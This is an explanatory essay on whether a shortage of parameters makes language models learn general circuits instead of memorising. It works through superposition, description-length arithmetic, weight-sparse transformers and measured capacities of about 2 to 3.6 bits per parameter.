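# Does a shortage of parameters make language models learn general circuits instead of memorising?

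## What exactly is being claimed?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Before training starts, its developers fix its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers (or weights) that training sets. Whatever the model retains from its training text has to fit into these parameters, and that text contains an enormous number of facts and phrasings in many languages. According to one argument, this limit is useful because a model without room to memorise every case separately will come to rely on general mechanisms that each handle many cases. For example, a single mechanism for completing sentences of the form "X is located in" could replace a very long list of memorised sentences.

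The argument combines a claim about what trained models contain with a claim about why they contain it, and the two claims need different kinds of evidence.

### How a language model works

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the numbers for "it" can include information from a noun ten words earlier. The feed-forward block then transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The software picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

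Training begins with random parameters. For each stretch of text, the training procedure compares the model's scores with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that token's score. Nobody specifies how the model should predict the token. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that models are trained rather than programmed, and that they learn strategies their developers cannot directly see.

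A correct answer may come from a general method or from memory. A lookup is a stored association that returns one answer for one input and doesn't help with others. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation, and a general circuit does this for many inputs, including some that never appeared in training. *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025) discusses why answers alone cannot show whether a model used a lookup or a general circuit, since the exact question may have been in the training text. That is a little too strong for small experiments, where the experimenter controls the training data and can hold some questions back. It is about right for commercial models trained on much of the web, which is why researchers look inside them.

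### How researchers trace a circuit

Examining single neurons, the basic units of the network, mostly fails in language models. In Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, Emmanuel Ameisen, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, explains the leading hypothesis for why, which is called superposition. A language model needs to represent every colour, every hour of the day, every city and the streets in each, which is far more than it has dimensions for. Under this hypothesis, it packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, where a feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that stands for a recognisable concept. With two neurons, for example, the activity is a point on a plane, and five features can point outward like the spokes of a wheel. Because the spokes are not all at right angles, each feature interferes somewhat with its neighbours, but the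 arrangement works tolerably as long as only a few features are active at a time.

Batson, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a lecture at Stanford, describes how the circuits team at Anthropic undoes the packing. The team records the model's activity on a very large amount of text and looks for a fixed dictionary of directions such that every recorded state is a sum of just a few of them. In practice this means minimising

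reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the absolute strengths of the active features),

where a larger λ forces the solution to use fewer features at once. Applied to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, the method gave about 30 million features. One of them responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in other languages, in photographs, and even in a sentence about driving from San Francisco to Marin that never names the bridge.

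A dictionary of features shows what the model represents at a given point, but not what produced that representation or what it affects. To connect the features, the team trains a replacement for the feed-forward blocks that computes with features instead of neurons. They then work backwards from the output word to find which features raised its score, which earlier features activated those, and so on to the input. They discard features with little influence, and people label the rest by reading the texts that activate them.

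This yields a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the answer changes as predicted. In one of Batson's cases, the prompt describes a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain and other symptoms, and asks for the one further symptom worth checking. The model answers "visual disturbances". The trace runs through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentions. When the team suppressed those features, the model answered decreased appetite instead and gave a rationale that fits a bile duct disorder. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the lecture, applied the procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller production model.

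The method takes the attention blocks as given without explaining them, and its stand-in only approximates the original model. Batson estimates that a trace reveals some non-trivial part of the computation for about 40% of the prompts the team tries. Suppression often has to go well past zero to have its full effect, probably because other parts of the model do the same work. Each trace also covers only one prompt, so showing that a circuit is general requires finding it at work on other prompts.

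As an example, Batson describes a feature, a small component of the model, that becomes active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. It also became active elsewhere in the training text, in places that looked random at first but required the same kind of addition. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where the next number was the end time of an observation that had started at a minute ending in 6 and would last just under 39 minutes. Another was a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume dated from 1960, so the year to predict was 1959 + 36, or 1995.

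This circuit is partly general and partly a lookup. The model has memorised a table in which 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5, as Batson readily says. The general part is the access mechanism, which finds and retrieves stored facts, and here it retrieves the same entry for very different kinds of text. Distinguishing the stored fact from the access mechanism makes much of the dispute easier to resolve.

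### The argument as its proponents state it

Ameisen applies the claim to languages. The example in the Latent Space interview is that a model that has learned the concept of heat doesn't need to learn it separately in French and Japanese. This is called sharing, which means using the same features or circuits for different presentations of one concept. The opposite, compartmentalisation, means keeping a separate internal copy for each presentation. Ameisen makes the same point in O'Reilly's *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*, citing as evidence that the same neurons respond to "Somebody is tall" and "Quelqu'un est grand". Ameisen also describes sharing there as the sensible arrangement, since nobody would want separate French and English brains.

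Ameisen says separate copies for each language would be "bad news" because the model would have to relearn everything from scratch in each one. This argument is about how much the model has to learn, so it would apply equally to a model with parameters to spare. Ameisen comes closer to an argument about storage when describing induction heads, which are pairs of attention heads that find the previous occurrence of a word in the text and copy what followed it. On this account, they let a model repeat text without using much of its capacity.

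The illustration about completing locations does not appear in O'Reilly's interview, Batson's lecture or the conversation that Frazier and colleagues published. The closest example in Batson's lecture is a traced question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Batson also says that a good abstraction applies in many situations, which fits the argument, but does not say in the lecture that a shortage of parameters produces such abstractions.

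Shortage is discussed explicitly in another conversation, Patel's interview with Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, both also at Anthropic, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* Bricken says that models trained to predict the text of the whole internet "just don't have enough capacity", and that they cram information in by using each neuron for many purposes. A single neuron may respond to Chinese, fishing and horses. This is superposition again, and it is easy to confuse with generality. Such a neuron does several unrelated jobs, whereas a general circuit does one job for many inputs. A shortage of parameters could well produce neurons like this without producing general circuits.

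Bricken concludes nearly the opposite: a model with too few parameters, rewarded for imitation, is less likely to have the space for deep and broad generalisations. Douglas adds that larger models share more between languages than smaller ones do, and finds this striking because a larger model has more room to keep the languages apart.

The full argument therefore has to combine Bricken's shortage, as the cause, with Ameisen's single concept of heat, as the effect. Neither of them makes that connection in these passages. The argument may still be correct, but it can't rest much on their authority.

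### Models as very large tables

The rival view is that models succeed by matching new inputs to old ones. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) states a strict version: models succeed at a task if the training text contains "sufficiently similar" tasks, and fail otherwise. It classifies tasks by difficulty and rarity, and predicts that rarity will affect a model's success more than a person's. For example, switching from chess to chmess, a version with slightly different rules, should worsen a language model's play more than a human's.

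The claim depends on what "sufficiently similar" means. If a model uses the same component to fill a gap in an astronomical table and to add 36 and 59, then those two tasks are similar for that model, however different they look. On this reading, the theory describes which tasks a model can do but leaves open what is inside it. General circuits would be one of the things that determine which tasks count as similar.

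Some evidence for the table picture comes from N-gram rules, which predict the next token from the few tokens just before it, using counts from the training text. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) reports that a set of these simple rules can match a transformer's top prediction up to 79% of the time on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. However, the matching rule for each prediction is chosen after the fact. The paper does not explain why a particular rule fits in a particular place, so its results can't be used to predict which rule will fit. If a transformer has general machinery for choosing among patterns, this kind of match would not reveal it.

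In a more elaborate version of the picture, the table holds small circuits instead of answers. A model has a fixed number of layers, so one pass through it cannot carry out a long series of dependent steps. But it can hold, in superposition, a vast number of circuits that each take only a few steps, can use another's output as input, and can tolerate some interference. The model would then behave capably by selecting suitable circuits and chaining them, without a broad model of the world.

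Circuits exist even in this version of the claim, and a shallow circuit can still be general. Induction heads are about as shallow as a circuit can be, with two attention heads in sequence, and they work on any repeated text, including names that never occurred in training. The remaining disagreement is about how many inputs one entry in the table handles, and whether they include new ones.

### Three claims and their predictions

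The argument from shortage contains three claims, and a person could accept the first without the others:

- **Existence:** trained models contain general circuits.
- **Cost:** a general circuit takes fewer parameters than memorising the cases it covers.
- **Shortage:** models form general circuits because they lack the parameters to memorise those cases.

The cost claim is largely a matter of counting bits. The shortage claim is more ambitious, and its predictions could turn out to be wrong. Capacity is the amount of information a model's parameters can hold, usually given in bits per parameter. Let C be a model's total capacity, and let M be the space its training material would take up if the model stored every case separately. Capacity pressure is the push on training that arises when M exceeds C, and it increases with the ratio M/C.

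An experimenter can raise that ratio by making C smaller or M larger. With the data held fixed, models with fewer parameters should share more. With the number of parameters held fixed, adding languages or facts should increase sharing. As long as M is below C, separate storage still fits, so shortage does not push training towards anything else. If general circuits appear well before M reaches C, something other than shortage produced them.

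The claim also predicts that arbitrary facts should resist compression, even when parameters are scarce. A rule saves space only where the cases have something in common. A stranger's name doesn't determine their date of birth, so a list of random birthdays has no description appreciably shorter than the list itself. A model without room for all these facts should lose some or get them wrong. The same limit applies to places. A model may have general machinery for completing "The Louvre is located in", but it still has to use some of its parameters to store the link between the Louvre and Paris.

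Both ways of raising the pressure on capacity can confound the experiment. A smaller model may be unable to build the general circuit, which is Bricken's worry. Extra examples of a pattern take more capacity to memorise, but they also provide more evidence of the underlying rule: ten thousand sums pin down the rules of addition better than a hundred do, whatever the size of the model. The most persuasive result would be for both manipulations to shift the model in the same direction, with the change occurring near the estimated limit of capacity.

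Most of what the Anthropic researchers describe comes from finished models, and a finished model can support only the existence claim. Tracing and intervention can show that particular features in a model produce the answer, and that the same features do so across many inputs. The cost claim compares that circuit with the collection of lookups that would have given the same answers. The model doesn't contain those lookups, so someone has to count or build them. The shortage claim is about what training would have produced with more parameters or less training data. Inspecting a single model can't reveal that, because a general circuit could have formed for reasons other than a shortage of parameters.

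Causes other than a shortage of parameters could produce the same circuit. Text in every language trains a shared circuit, while only French text trains a French copy, so the shared one may develop faster. This is close to Ameisen's own reason. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, can also favour a general solution over a memorised one by penalising it less, with no change in the number of parameters.

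## Why would a general circuit need fewer parameters?

The claim that general circuits are cheaper than memorising is a claim about bits, and information theory has a standard way to count them. A sender who wants to transmit a table of data can send every entry in full. Alternatively, the sender can transmit a rule that predicts many of the entries, followed by whatever the rule gets wrong or leaves open. The length of the second message is

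L(rule) + L(data given rule),

with both terms in bits. This total is the description length. If a rule gives the correct entry a probability of p, that entry still costs −log2(p) bits to send: nothing if the rule was certain of it, one bit if the rule narrowed it down to two equally likely options.

A rule shortens the total description when it saves more bits on the data than the rule itself takes to describe. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same condition to neural networks, with the parameters in place of the rule. Parameters that take more bits to describe must save correspondingly more bits on the data.

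### Ten thousand towns

Take 10,000 towns spread evenly over 200 countries, with nothing in a town's name to indicate where it is. Picking out one of 200 equally likely countries takes log2(200), or about 7.64 bits, so the whole table takes

10,000 × 7.64 ≈ 76,400 bits.

Training text states such facts in many ways: "X is located in", "the country where you will find X is", and so on. Say there are 20 phrasings in each of 10 languages. A model that learned every phrasing as its own set of lookups would hold 200 tables with identical contents:

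200 × 76,400 ≈ 15.3 million bits.

Researchers have measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in small language models. At that capacity, one table fills about 21,000 parameters and 200 tables fill about 4.2 million.

The alternative is one table with a shared access mechanism. The mechanism has to recognise all 200 phrasings as the same question, find the town, and give the country's name in the right language. This design needs 199 fewer tables, so it takes fewer bits overall unless the mechanism needs more than about 15.2 million bits.

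Nobody can calculate exactly how many bits such a mechanism needs, but part of the total is easy to estimate. In the worst case, every town has an unrelated name in each language, and the mechanism has to record which town each foreign name refers to. That takes log2(10,000), or about 13.3 bits, per name, which comes to about 1.2 million bits for the nine languages beyond the first. (Separate tables don't need these bits, because nothing has to match the French entries with the English ones.) About 14 million bits are left for recognising phrasings and everything else, which is ample.

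With less repetition, the advantage can disappear. If there are two languages and one phrasing in each, sharing saves one table of 76,400 bits, but matching up the unrelated names takes about 133,000 bits, so two separate tables take less space. If the model also has to store a second fact of the same size about each town, the same matching works for both facts, and sharing again takes fewer bits as long as the rest of the mechanism is small. A general circuit therefore saves space only when it is used enough to make up for the fixed number of bits it needs.

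The saving in this example comes entirely from how the model accesses the facts. Storing them still takes the original 76,400 bits, and only a regularity in the facts can reduce that number.

Place-name endings are one such regularity. Suppose 300 of the towns have names ending in "-owice", and 290 of those are in Poland. Listing the countries of all 300 separately takes about 2,290 bits. Stating the rule takes about 31 bits (five letters at 4.7 bits each, plus 7.64 bits for the country). Identifying the ten exceptions and their countries takes about 145 more, for a total of about 176 bits. If only four towns had the ending, stating the rule would take slightly more bits than listing their countries. Even with 300, the rule shortens the full table by less than 3%. Real place names contain many regularities like this, and real towns are not spread evenly over countries, so a realistic table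 would be shorter than 76,400 bits, though still mostly a list.

### What exactly is scarce?

Description length penalises every bit of the rule. A limit on parameters is a weaker constraint because it only sets a maximum. Ordinary training minimises only L(data given rule), which *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) identifies with the usual training loss. A billion-parameter model could hold all 200 tables in less than 0.5% of its parameters, and the loss would not directly reward merging them. Any pressure to merge the tables has to come from the need to fit the rest of the training text into the same parameters.

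The number of parameters is also a poor measure of L(rule). *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers can often compress trained networks far below the size their parameter counts suggest. A large network may therefore contain a simple rule in a format that uses many parameters.

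Yang and colleagues measure the training run, so they don't have to choose a code for the parameters. They train a network on successive blocks of data and, before adding each block, count the bits needed to encode its labels using the current network. They add up these counts and subtract the number of bits needed to encode all the same labels using the final network. The difference is roughly how much the network had to learn. In their tests on two standard sets of small images, this difference correlated with the gap between training and test performance at 0.9 or higher.

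By the same method of counting, a model with separate tables has to learn each town's country 200 times and loses 15.3 million bits to poor predictions along the way. A model with a shared table can learn a fact in English and then predict it correctly in French. This puts numbers on Ameisen's argument about relearning. The arithmetic is nearly identical for storage and learning, so the town calculation cannot show whether a model shares a table because it saves storage or because it saves learning.

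Weight decay penalises the size of the weights rather than their number, but a small weight can still contain a lot of information. Abudy and colleagues illustrate this by writing each weight as a fraction. A weight of 0.1 is 1/10, which is short, whereas the smaller weight 0.02234 is 1117/50,000, which is longer. In principle, a single very precise weight could encode an entire body of text.

They compared penalties on description length with penalties on weight size in small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time. They began with networks that already solved a task perfectly, such as predicting strings of well-matched parentheses, and let a search procedure modify them under each penalty. The perfect network for parentheses took 113 bits to describe, and the search kept a network of that size when the penalty was description length. With a penalty on the absolute size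 of the weights, it moved to a network of 753 bits, and with a penalty on their squares, the form closest to weight decay, to one of 1,140 bits. Test loss for these two networks was 7.5% and 10.7% above the optimum, respectively. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, had already found that for one simple formal language the correct solution is not an optimum of the standard objectives, even with such weight penalties added. A penalty on weight size is at best a rough substitute for a penalty on description length, although these are tiny networks on artificial tasks, and weight decay does favour general solutions in other small models, notably those that show grokking, a late jump from memorising to generalising.

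The other two things that can be scarce are dimensions and connections. A layer's width, meaning its number of dimensions, limits what the model can represent at one moment, whereas the parameter count limits what it can store over its whole training. Connections are the nonzero weights between components, and an experimenter can make them scarce without limiting the number of neurons.

### An experiment with scarce connections

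In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, a model cannot easily spread a concept over many parts of the network.

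To measure the effect, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions. One task is to close a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could perform it with everything else frozen at its average activity. They compared sparse and ordinary dense models with the same loss on the training distribution, and required the extracted circuits to reach the same loss on the tasks. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections. Its circuit for closing strings has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers which type it is, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

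In another set of runs, Gao and colleagues made the models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. Loss improved and the circuits became smaller. When they kept the total size fixed and removed more connections, the circuits still became smaller but the models got worse. The best results therefore came from combining few connections with many neurons, which is rather different from running out of storage. Widening the network even adds some storage, because the positions of the nonzero weights also carry information. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, specifying the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11.4 bits.

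The team gave each model a separate dense table for the frequencies of token pairs, so that the sparse weights, the restricted part of the network, would not have to memorise them. They report that the table improved the loss, which means some memorising was worth doing even in these models.

Gao and colleagues describe their circuits as "substantially simpler and more general". The measurements support "simpler", but their analysis of a circuit that counts brackets gives reason to doubt "more general". The circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over all the preceding text, and predicts a double bracket if the average is high enough. This works on typical code, but an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can make the model close a flat list twice, and a very long nested list dilutes the average until the model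 closes it only once. Dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists.

A circuit that averages instead of counting needs few connections and handles many inputs, including new ones. It is therefore general in a sense, but it doesn't compute the rule that a programmer would write down. The main comparison measures how small a circuit is on a fixed set of tasks, but doesn't test whether sparse models cope better than dense ones with unfamiliar inputs. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability.

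### Training may miss the cheaper solution

Even when a general circuit is clearly the shortest solution, training has to reach it by small adjustments from a random start. Shaw and colleagues tested this with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. They wrote a short program for parity and compiled it into the weights of a transformer, so they knew a compact solution existed. They then trained transformers of the same kind from random weights, using an objective that explicitly penalised description length.

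| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on unfamiliar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not applicable | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Loss plus description length | about 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Loss plus description length | about 870 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-set model is more than 3,000 times shorter and scores much better on the objective. Training from random weights still produced a long solution that fits the training strings but does little better than guessing on others. In a simpler network, Shaw and colleagues traced part of this failure to how the weights cluster. The compact solution uses a few tightly grouped values, which take few bits to encode, while training produced one broad group.

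This result is evidence against assuming that models will learn a solution just because it is more compact. A parameter limit gives training a much less direct incentive to find compact solutions than an explicit penalty on every bit, and here even the penalty was not enough. Models trained on several languages can also fail to learn a single solution that would work for all of them. However, parity is notoriously difficult for transformers, and a mechanism for "X is located in" may be much easier to learn gradually, since recognising even two phrasings as equivalent already helps.

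### Packing instead of abstracting

A model short of space can also resort to superposition, which requires no general rule at all.

The smallest example has two features and one dimension. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. If the model gives the dimension to one feature and ignores the other, its expected error is p. It can instead store both, using positive values for the first feature and negative values for the second. Reading the positive and negative parts separately then recovers both features, except when both are present and cancel out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected error of this method as 2p². If p is 1%, ignoring a feature gives an expected error of 0.01 and storing both gives 0.0002, which is fifty times smaller.

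The two features could be Chinese text and fishing. Packing them together causes little interference because they rarely occur together, and it doesn't matter whether they have anything in common.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training finds such arrangements without help. They trained very small networks to compress a list of features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on how often they were active. If they were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was active 20% of the time, it kept four, in two opposing pairs. At 10%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

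The same work showed that a small network can compute absolute values in superposition. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger, sparser ones. If so, a model could pack together many narrow circuits as well as many features. Computing features requires a wider layer than storing them, however. According to theoretical results that Shi and colleagues review, a layer can represent a million yes-or-no features in about twenty dimensions, ignoring constant factors, but computing that many, for certain families of functions, needs a width in the thousands.

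Elhage and colleagues had given their networks unlimited data, so there was nothing to gain by memorising examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) limited the data. Their inputs had 10,000 possible features, each active one time in a thousand, and the narrow layer again had as few as two dimensions. With two dimensions and a small training set, the network memorised the individual examples, storing them in superposition as points spaced evenly around a circle. With thousands of examples, it instead represented five of the features, arranged in a pentagon, and largely ignored the other 9,995. As the training set grew between these sizes, test performance got worse before it got better.

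In one set of experiments, more evidence for each feature explains a network's switch from memorising examples to representing features better than a lack of room for memorising does. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose follow-up appeared alongside the paper, varied the weight decay, which restricts how far apart the network can place the examples. If lack of room caused the switch, stronger weight decay should have brought it on sooner, but it made no difference. The switch depended instead on repetition. Networks began to represent features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data, over a range of feature frequencies. The pattern was less clean with more dimensions, and Jermyn didn't vary the number of parameters, so his results don't rule out shortage as an explanation in general.

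Jermyn also repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. The network stored that example alongside four general features and dropped the fifth. Evidently, a memorised item can take up space that a general feature would otherwise use, and repetition can be enough to cause this.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) connects the toy networks with real language models. It treats tokens as the features and examines the vectors that each model uses to score them, across four families of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. These vectors far outnumber each model's dimensions, and their average squared overlap falls roughly in proportion to 1/width, as geometry predicts in that case. In the paper's toy network, stronger weight decay reduced superposition until the network represented only about as many features as it had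 dimensions. The two kinds of scarcity therefore have opposite effects here, because narrow layers make superposition more useful while a penalty on weights discourages it.

A network that is too narrow can leave features out instead of packing them all in, as Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) found in *Emergent phases of superposition*. Below a critical width, their networks left some features out entirely, even when all features were equally common and equally important. Above it, they represented every feature, with overlaps. The critical width grows roughly as E × log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. When some features were rarer than others, the rare ones were more likely to be missing.

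The experimenters generated the features independently, so these toy networks had no rule to find. The experiments show that a network can respond to scarcity by packing features or forgetting them, but they don't show what a model does when its data also contain a regularity worth learning.

Superposition also saves dimensions much more easily than it saves parameters. In the toy networks, each extra feature needs its own column of weights, with one weight per dimension, so the number of parameters keeps rising as features are added to a layer of fixed width. The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from trained networks, so it already includes any savings from how they pack features together. At that rate, a model with 100,000 parameters can store fewer than five of the 200 separate town tables, however its features are arranged.

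## Do models turn from memorising to rules when storage runs out?

To test the shortage claim on data that do contain regularities, an experimenter has to measure a model's memorisation separately from its general learning. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) do this in *How much do language models memorize?* by counting the bits needed to encode a passage using a model's predictions.

Suppose a sender already has a reference model, which stands for what can be known about such text in general. If the trained model shortens the code for one particular passage even further, the extra saving comes from information about that passage. Morris and colleagues call this unintended memorisation:

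bits needed with the reference model alone − bits needed with both models.

In practice, they encode each passage with either the reference model or the trained model, whichever gives it the higher probability. If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 120 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 80 bits of it. If it takes 230 bits with the trained model, the count is zero. Anything the trained model has learned that the reference model also captures counts as generalisation.

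### Filling a model with random strings

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training models on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits and gave no help in predicting any other, so there was nothing to generalise. Any bits a model saved when encoding the strings therefore had to come from memorising them.

"How much do language models memorize?" describes experiments that trained transformers of between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, built like OpenAI's early model GPT-2, on larger and larger sets of strings. The models memorised small sets completely. On larger sets, the total number of memorised bits levelled off at about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

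Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not add storage. All these figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the strings.

### Why other measurements come out lower

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had estimated that models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, giving each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and workplace. Each person's facts, excluding the name, amount to 47.6 bits. They calculated what a model knew from its loss on the names and facts, ignoring the surrounding words. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached just over 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none exceeded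 2.3. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Part of the gap probably comes from what the two teams count. Morris and colleagues count every token of a string. Allen-Zhu and Li don't count what a model learns about reading and writing the sentences, although that takes parameters too. The amount of training also differs. When a set of random strings was just large enough to fill the 6.86-million-parameter model, each string appeared about 57,000 times during training.

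Sentences and short training cannot be the whole explanation. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained models on randomly generated triples, in the form (Paris, capital_of, France), instead of sentences, and showed each fact up to 40,000 times. On the larger sets of facts, the smallest models that got every fact right still stored only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. They report that the number of facts a model can store grows exponentially with its width, but the total number of parameters grew nearly in step with the facts. This is because every entity in their data has its own token, and every token needs its own row of parameters. In the largest experiment, those rows made up 99% of the model.

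Two other measurements are also lower. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives a lower bound of 2.00 bits per parameter for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured 0.785 bits per parameter in two-layer transformers that had to memorise random answers to pairs of numbers.

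| Measurement | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | 3.5 to 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | about 2 (about 1 with fewer repetitions) |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples, all recalled correctly | 2.04 to 2.19 on larger sets |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random sequences, in an adapter | at least 2.00 |
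| Song and Ye | Random answers to pairs of numbers | 0.785 |

Capacity therefore depends on the model's design, the form of the data and the training. To test whether behaviour changes at the capacity limit, researchers have to measure that limit in the models they are using.

Allen-Zhu and Li's study also bears on whether models share one stored fact across different phrasings. They wrote 50 sentence templates for each kind of fact. If a model kept a separate copy of a fact for every template, like the separate tables in the town example, its measured capacity would drop below a tenth of a bit per parameter. Instead, capacity stayed at about 2 bits per parameter. It was slightly lower when each person had a single fixed biography, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to the models memorising sentence structure. These models evidently stored a fact once and used it for many phrasings. But the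 capacity figure comes from models that are nearly full, so we can't tell from it whether a model with room to spare would keep duplicates.

Basareh and colleagues also built sets of facts using symmetric relations. If a relation is symmetric, like "sibling of", half the facts follow from the other half. In sets of 360 facts or more, symmetric facts fit in narrower models than the same number of random facts did. The shortage claim predicts this, but it happened only when the team tuned several training settings, including weight decay. When they tuned just the learning rate and the batch size, symmetric facts needed models as wide as random facts did. So even in the smallest models that could store the facts, a lack of space was not enough to make training exploit the symmetry. The team tested the models only on facts from the training set, so the results don't show that the models could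 apply symmetry to new facts.

### When real text outgrows the model

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment on 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, after removing duplicates. Their main reference model was the one that compressed the evaluation text best, and it could be much larger than the model under test.

As the training set grew, the amount a model had memorised rose and then fell. Its predictions on unseen text got worse and then improved, a pattern called double descent. Morris and colleagues estimated the information in the training set and the model's capacity, and found that the improvement began where the two were equal. They also tested whether models could complete a passage exactly when given its first half. Models trained on very small sets completed every training passage, but those trained on very large sets did almost no better on training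 passages than on unseen ones, so their correct completions came from generalisation.

Morris and colleagues suggest, as one theory, that when a model can no longer memorise passages one by one, "it is forced to share information between datapoints to save capacity". This is very close to the claim that a shortage of parameters makes models learn general circuits instead of memorising.

The point at which models switch from memorising to rules varies with the ratio of data to capacity, M/C. This supports the idea that running out of storage causes the switch. If only the amount of evidence mattered, models of different sizes should switch after about the same number of passages.

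Results after the turn are harder to interpret because the extra text also gives the model more evidence. Some of the fall in memorisation also comes from the choice of reference model. A passage counts as zero memorisation whenever the reference model predicts it better than the model being tested, so a small model that predicts worse will appear to have memorised less. The improvement on unseen text need not mean that new circuits have formed, and Morris and colleagues measured only predictions, without looking inside the models. A model that drops the details of individual passages will make fewer confident mistakes on other passages, even if its general circuits stay the same.

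Commercial models are also trained on far more text than it takes to reach the turn. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 29 billion bits. Even if each token took one bit to store, the text would need about 500 times that capacity. Models like this are all well past the turn, so crossing it cannot explain why one of them generalises better than another.

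### Four sums and a very small model

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, kept the data fixed and varied the size of the model. In one task, they trained models on every sum and difference of two digits from 0 to 9 except 5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5, then tested each of those four ten times. In a separate task, the models had to memorise 50 statements of the form "Capital of X is Y". In a third set of runs, the models trained on both tasks.

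| Parameters (arithmetic task) | Arithmetic score | Withheld cases | Capitals | Withheld cases, both tasks | Capitals, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 100% | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 0 of 40 | 2.0% |
| 5,260 | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 87.6% |
| 19,940 | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.63 million | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

On arithmetic alone, the results appear to confirm that models turn to rules when storage runs out. The smallest model solved the withheld cases but could not memorise the capitals, while every larger model memorised the capitals but failed the withheld cases. Barron and White conclude that small models must learn the underlying structure because they cannot store the training data. The pattern held when they gave all the models the same weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training). Training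 the largest model for 1.5 million steps instead of 30,000 did not help it solve the withheld cases.

But the smallest model hadn't learned to add. On problems with numbers up to 19, excluding single-digit ones, it got 0% of the sums and 4.75% of the differences right. Barron and White call its success narrow extrapolation. They withheld only four cases, all made from the same two digits, and recorded the highest score each model reached during training on a test that included those cases. Their tables give one score per model, with no range over different random starts. The largest model also had more layers and a learning rate a thousand times lower, so it differed from the others in more than size.

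It is also unclear whether the smallest model, with 1,460 parameters, was short of storage. The answers to its 196 training problems amount to about 830 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold over 5,000 bits, and even at the 0.785 that Song and Ye measured, it could hold about 1,150. But it failed to memorise 50 capitals, which come to about 1,600 bits if each is treated as about seven random letters, so its real capacity may have been well below the estimates from larger models.

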